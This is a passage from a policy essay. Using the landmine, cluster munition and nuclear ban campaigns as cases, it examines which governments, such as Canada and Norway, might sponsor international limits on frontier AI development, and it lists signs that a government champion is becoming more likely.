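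Motives are also hard to observe, because a government that wants praise and one that cares about the victims will make the same speeches. They should behave differently once the praise stops. Britain won credit in 2008 for giving up its cluster munitions. Article 36 reports that by 2015 it was trying to stop treaty members from condemning "any cluster munition use, by any actor", because it did not want to criticize the Saudi-led coalition's use of them in Yemen. That fits a desire for praise, but loyalty to an ally explains it just as well.

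Nearly any government could win praise by championing a limit, so other conditions must determine which ones try. The treaty histories suggest four: the sponsor gives up little by accepting the limit, a minister is personally committed, there is domestic pressure, and campaigners know the officials in charge. Norway clearly met the last three in 2006.

### Canada in three roles

Canada led the effort to ban landmines, narrowed the treaty on cluster munitions, and now promotes international oversight of AI but not a limit on it. Comparing Canada's positions on these three issues holds constant much that differs between countries, such as size, alliances and neighbors.

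| | Landmines, 1996–97 | Cluster munitions, 2007–08 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of leader | Vacant | Taken by Norway | Crowded for oversight, vacant for limits |
| Washington's position | Refused a total ban | Stayed away | Rejects global rules |
| Main cost to Canada | Small | Trouble in joint operations | Trade and investment |
| Committed minister | Axworthy | None evident | Carney, for a stability board |
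| Party in office | Liberal | Conservative | Liberal |
| What Canada did | Championed a ban | Joined, with an exception | Signed two texts, proposed a board |

The United States opposed binding rules in all three cases, and Canada had a tradition of humanitarian diplomacy throughout, so neither factor can explain why Canada behaved differently from one case to another.

The desire for praise explains part of the difference. Norway had the leading role by the time the cluster munition talks began, so Canada could have been second at best. But the desire for praise doesn't explain why Canada fought for Article 21, the exception for joint operations, even though campaigners criticized it for doing so. The better explanation is that Canada, which had never used cluster munitions, could easily give them up but could not easily give up operations alongside American forces. A government's willingness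 to champion a limit therefore depends partly on the whole burden the limit places on it, including the effect on its allies.

Championing limits on frontier AI would have a modest direct cost for Canada. *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026) describes how Canadian research shaped the field while the biggest developers grew abroad. A cap set above the level of today's best models would not affect Cohere, the leading Canadian developer, for some time. The indirect cost could be much higher. Canada is in a trade war with the United States, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* notes that Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data center in Alberta.

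Canada's government also worries about foreign control of AI. South China Morning Post's *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance* (2026) reports that when Prime Minister Mark Carney presented the national strategy in June, he said Canada had been slow to adopt the technology and that others could "weaponise" it against Canadians. A general AI bill had died in Parliament in January 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Carney's government has replaced it with a plan to build Canadian computing capacity, pass laws against particular harms, and form coalitions issue by issue. A country that fears dependence on American AI will want more AI of its own, which makes it less likely to sponsor a cap.

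Carney wants a role in global AI policy. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that he urged coordinated oversight at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, the day after he met the Chinese president. Canada's account of that meeting included no mechanism or timetable. Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, seems less eager for attention. In September he said the talks on a stability board were not something "that one country is trying to take credit for", according to paNOW's *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). This may be tact, since other governments join more readily when they can share the credit, but it is very different from Axworthy's surprise invitation in 1996.

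Three episodes are too few to show which condition matters most. A Liberal government championed a limit once, when Axworthy, one of its ministers, was committed to a ban. The Liberal government of Prime Minister Carney has so far not done so, and the obvious difference is that he is committed to an institution rather than a ban.

### Norway's retreat on nuclear weapons

After its success with cluster munitions, Norway tried the same approach on nuclear weapons. EUNPDC's *Follow-up initiatives and challenges* describes the aim as a norm that most states would accept and that would then stigmatize the weapons even for countries outside the treaty. In 2010 Norway and Switzerland got a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to express "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any nuclear use. Norway hosted the first intergovernmental conference on those consequences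 in Oslo in March 2013, and 127 governments attended. Mexico and Austria hosted the next two in 2014.

By then Norway was no longer leading. The Labour-led government had lost the September 2013 election, and a Conservative-led coalition had replaced it. The new government declined to sign the pledge that Austria used to turn the conferences toward a ban. It voted against opening negotiations in 2016 and stayed away from the 2017 talks, where 122 states adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

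The change of government only partly explains why Norway stopped leading. Jonas Gahr Støre, who was foreign minister when this work began, became prime minister in 2021. Norway then sent an observer to the first meeting of the treaty's members but did not join, because membership would conflict with NATO's reliance on nuclear weapons. Labour had also promised only to discuss what the weapons do, not to support a ban. The election ended Norway's leadership, but Norway might not have joined the treaty even if the government had not changed. This is a reason to doubt that Norway's current call for control of AI will grow into a demand for limits.

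A long process is risky for a campaign that depends on one government. Suppose a sponsoring government has a 20% chance each year of losing office or interest. It has about a 77% chance of lasting the 14 months from Canada's landmine invitation to the signing, and about a 64% chance of lasting the two years of the Oslo Process. Over the seven years of the nuclear campaign, the chance falls to 21%. With four such sponsors whose risks are independent, the chance that at least one lasts seven years is 61%. The nuclear ban survived Norway's departure because Austria, Mexico and others carried on.

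Norway's next general election is not due until 2029, so Støre may have time. France's sponsorship is less secure, since President Emmanuel Macron's final term ends in May 2027.

### Could a ban without the great powers work?

A state with no leading AI company gives up almost nothing by renouncing frontier development, but it also changes little. If Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway banned the training of more capable models, the American and Chinese developers would carry on as before. Such a ban might do harm if the public concluded that somebody had dealt with the danger, or if careful researchers moved to countries with no rules.

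This argument is incomplete because some of these states host data centers, which gives them leverage over the developers but also a reason not to use it. Canada could forbid the largest training runs in Alberta. But a company could move the run elsewhere, and the government would have driven away an investor that is putting 6.5 times as much into one data center as the C$2 billion Ottawa has committed to computing.

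Supporters of a ban could first argue that the stigma it creates can influence even states that don't join. Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015) finds that the landmine treaty changed the behavior of states that never joined, including the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Preventing Suffering Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2017) reported that most of the three dozen countries outside the treaty were abiding by it. In 2014 the Obama administration adopted nearly all of the landmine ban. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* attributes this to years of campaigners and politicians exploiting the gap between what American officials said about mines and what they did.

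Stigma works slowly, though. It took 17 years to bring the United States close to the landmine ban, and American policy has since moved away from it. Support among members can also weaken, and Responsible Statecraft describes unusual divisions among the treaty's traditional champions as five European states withdrew. Mines were also a marginal weapon whose use left visible evidence, whereas a training run takes place inside a building and is expected by developers and their governments to be very profitable. Stigma is therefore not a reliable way to restrain them within a few years.

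Market access could work faster. The European Commission can already require a developer to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the European market, but this power does not cover models that a company uses only in-house. Bello proposes that Canada and the European Union jointly demand information about such unreleased models. If companies had to provide this information in order to sell their released models in Europe, governments would gain some influence over research in California. The requirement would have less effect on Chinese developers and none on a military program.

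Chip-making equipment is potentially the strongest lever, and it is held by governments that have already signed something. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. A German company supplies the optics, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never licensed the export of these machines to China. If it used the same lever against the United States, Washington could retaliate at once, because important parts of the machines come from American factories. Installed machines would also keep making chips for years unless ASML stopped servicing them. The Netherlands would be risking its most valuable company, and it does not appear to have considered such a move.

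The last reply is that a small state can prepare a text for the great powers to adopt later. In 1958 Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and no prospect of any, began asking the UN General Assembly to act against their spread. The Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union later wrote much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. A group of states could do something similar for AI, and some lawyers are willing to help. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal work in response to the companies' warnings.

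The Irish example took ten years, and the superpowers liked the idea because it mainly restricted other countries. The United States and China might accept a rule that kept the most dangerous models away from everyone else long before they accepted one that capped their own. That limit might be worth having, but it would not stop the leading companies.

Preparing a text is the least demanding of the four options and requires no confrontation. But the text is useful only if the great powers change their minds, and pressure on markets or equipment might help change them. It would make sense for a sponsor to start with the text and work out with its partners what pressure they could sustain.

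### Middle-power coalitions and their critics

Most proposals for middle-power cooperation on AI in 2026 were about access, testing and independence. In a speech at Davos in January, Carney called for "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues. The Council on Foreign Relations says the goal for AI is to spare countries a choice between dominant states and the giant American cloud companies. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed that Europe work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating models, verification and early warning. According to paNOW, she also wanted to invite the main laboratories to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier".

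Pacing is close to a limit, but under her proposal the companies would do the pacing and Europe would assist. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to go much further. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) asks them to act now instead of "waiting for another warning shot".

Some critics doubt the motives behind calls to slow AI development. On 16 September the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that these calls serve the interests of American companies that are already ahead. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, warned the same day that a few Silicon Valley firms would write the rules and "pull up the ladder behind them". He also dismissed numerical estimates of extinction risk as guesswork. These objections have some force, since a pause at today's level of capability would preserve the leaders' advantage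 over Cohere and Mistral, and the leaders would probably write the details to suit themselves if governments let them. But a cap set above the current frontier would bind the leading companies first and leave Cohere and Mistral room to catch up. France and Canada therefore have less reason to fear such a cap than their ministers and executives suggest.

In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed a rival plan, a coalition led by the United States to set rules and standards (PYMNTS, *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules*, 2026). American leadership would solve the problem of jurisdiction, since Washington can regulate most of the leading developers directly. But it would also give the final say to an administration that does not want strict rules. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the president's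 accord lets AI companies decide the scope of their own oversight.

### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

President Trump rejected international rules throughout the autumn but conceded that AI was dangerous enough to need some management. In mid-September he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. Later that month, after a summit with China, his government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

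At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements". Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), a report from the Indian agency IANS, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the word as "globalist" instead of "robust". The difference matters to a possible sponsor because "robust" would mean that he objects to any strict rule, while "globalist" would mean that he might accept one he had negotiated himself. He went on to oppose anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, which favors the first reading, but his interest in guardrails favors the second.

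President Xi Jinping has been friendlier to international cooperation but has not proposed a limit either. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he called for AI to remain under human control. At the same summit, he described AI and the digital economy as engines of growth and urged countries to adopt the technology more widely. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that China also chaired the preparatory talks, where the chair, Chen Xu, said members had reached an important consensus on AI. He said it covered safe deployment and responsible use, neither of which commits members to slower development.

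Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary added that humans would always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. Days earlier, in a sign of continuing rivalry, the United States had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The leaders also divided their attention between AI, wars and nuclear arms when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way summit that day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

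On Petrova's theory, American opposition should make championing limits on AI more attractive. But China speaks in favor of international cooperation on AI, so an American ally that proposed a limit could look as if it were helping Beijing, especially if people doubted that China would comply. Governments that joined the landmine and cluster munition treaties did not face this problem, because the United States, Russia and China all stayed outside them, and joining did not mean siding with one against another. An AI proposal that Washington and Beijing both disliked might therefore be easier to sponsor.

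The bilateral dialogue could also discourage sponsors, who may reasonably prefer to wait for its results. But a dialogue with no published text or deadline could keep them waiting for years, much as slow progress in the CCW has kept supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty negotiating in Geneva.

### Signs to watch for

The evidence on what leads governments to sponsor campaigns comes mostly from campaigns that won, and none of them threatened an industry as valuable as AI. With that caveat, seven developments would make a government champion more likely.

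1. A governing party promises a specific limit in writing. Norway's coalition agreement of 2005 gave campaigners something to enforce. Promises can fail, as Labour's promise of a British AI law has so far. No governing party appears to have promised a cap, pause or ban.

2. A foreign ministry assigns staff to the limit. Norway set up its special project on cluster munitions eight months before it announced a conference. AI institutes employ experts, but their job is to test models, and diplomats would have to recruit other governments.

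3. A state institute publishes a level of capability that no developer should exceed without proof of control. Campaigners could use an official threshold as they used Norway's tests of the M85. The international standards that Britain's institute is preparing for the G20 meeting in Miami are an early chance to look for one.

4. Several governments act together, so that each has less to fear from Washington. Norway wanted Britain at its first conference partly for this reason, and Canada's conduct on cluster munitions shows what a close ally does when it feels exposed. The European Union would be the most valuable partner because it can answer tariffs with its own.

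5. Somebody prepares an alternative forum before the current one fails. Norway did so in 2006, but the sponsors of a treaty on autonomous weapons apparently did not in 2026. The test for AI will come during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and a draft text circulating among like-minded governments by the summer would be a good sign.

6. An AI system injures many people and investigators trace the cause to its developer. The September call came within weeks of the summer's break-ins, and the war in Lebanon helped Norway to find partners. Such a disaster would probably do more to win followers than to create a first sponsor, because every government would see the same pictures and most would wait for another to move.

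7. The United States and China put a specific restriction in writing, even a narrow one. American and Soviet interest is what turned Ireland's resolution into a treaty. A written restriction would greatly lower the cost of asking for more, since a smaller government could then present its proposal as an extension of what both powers had already accepted.
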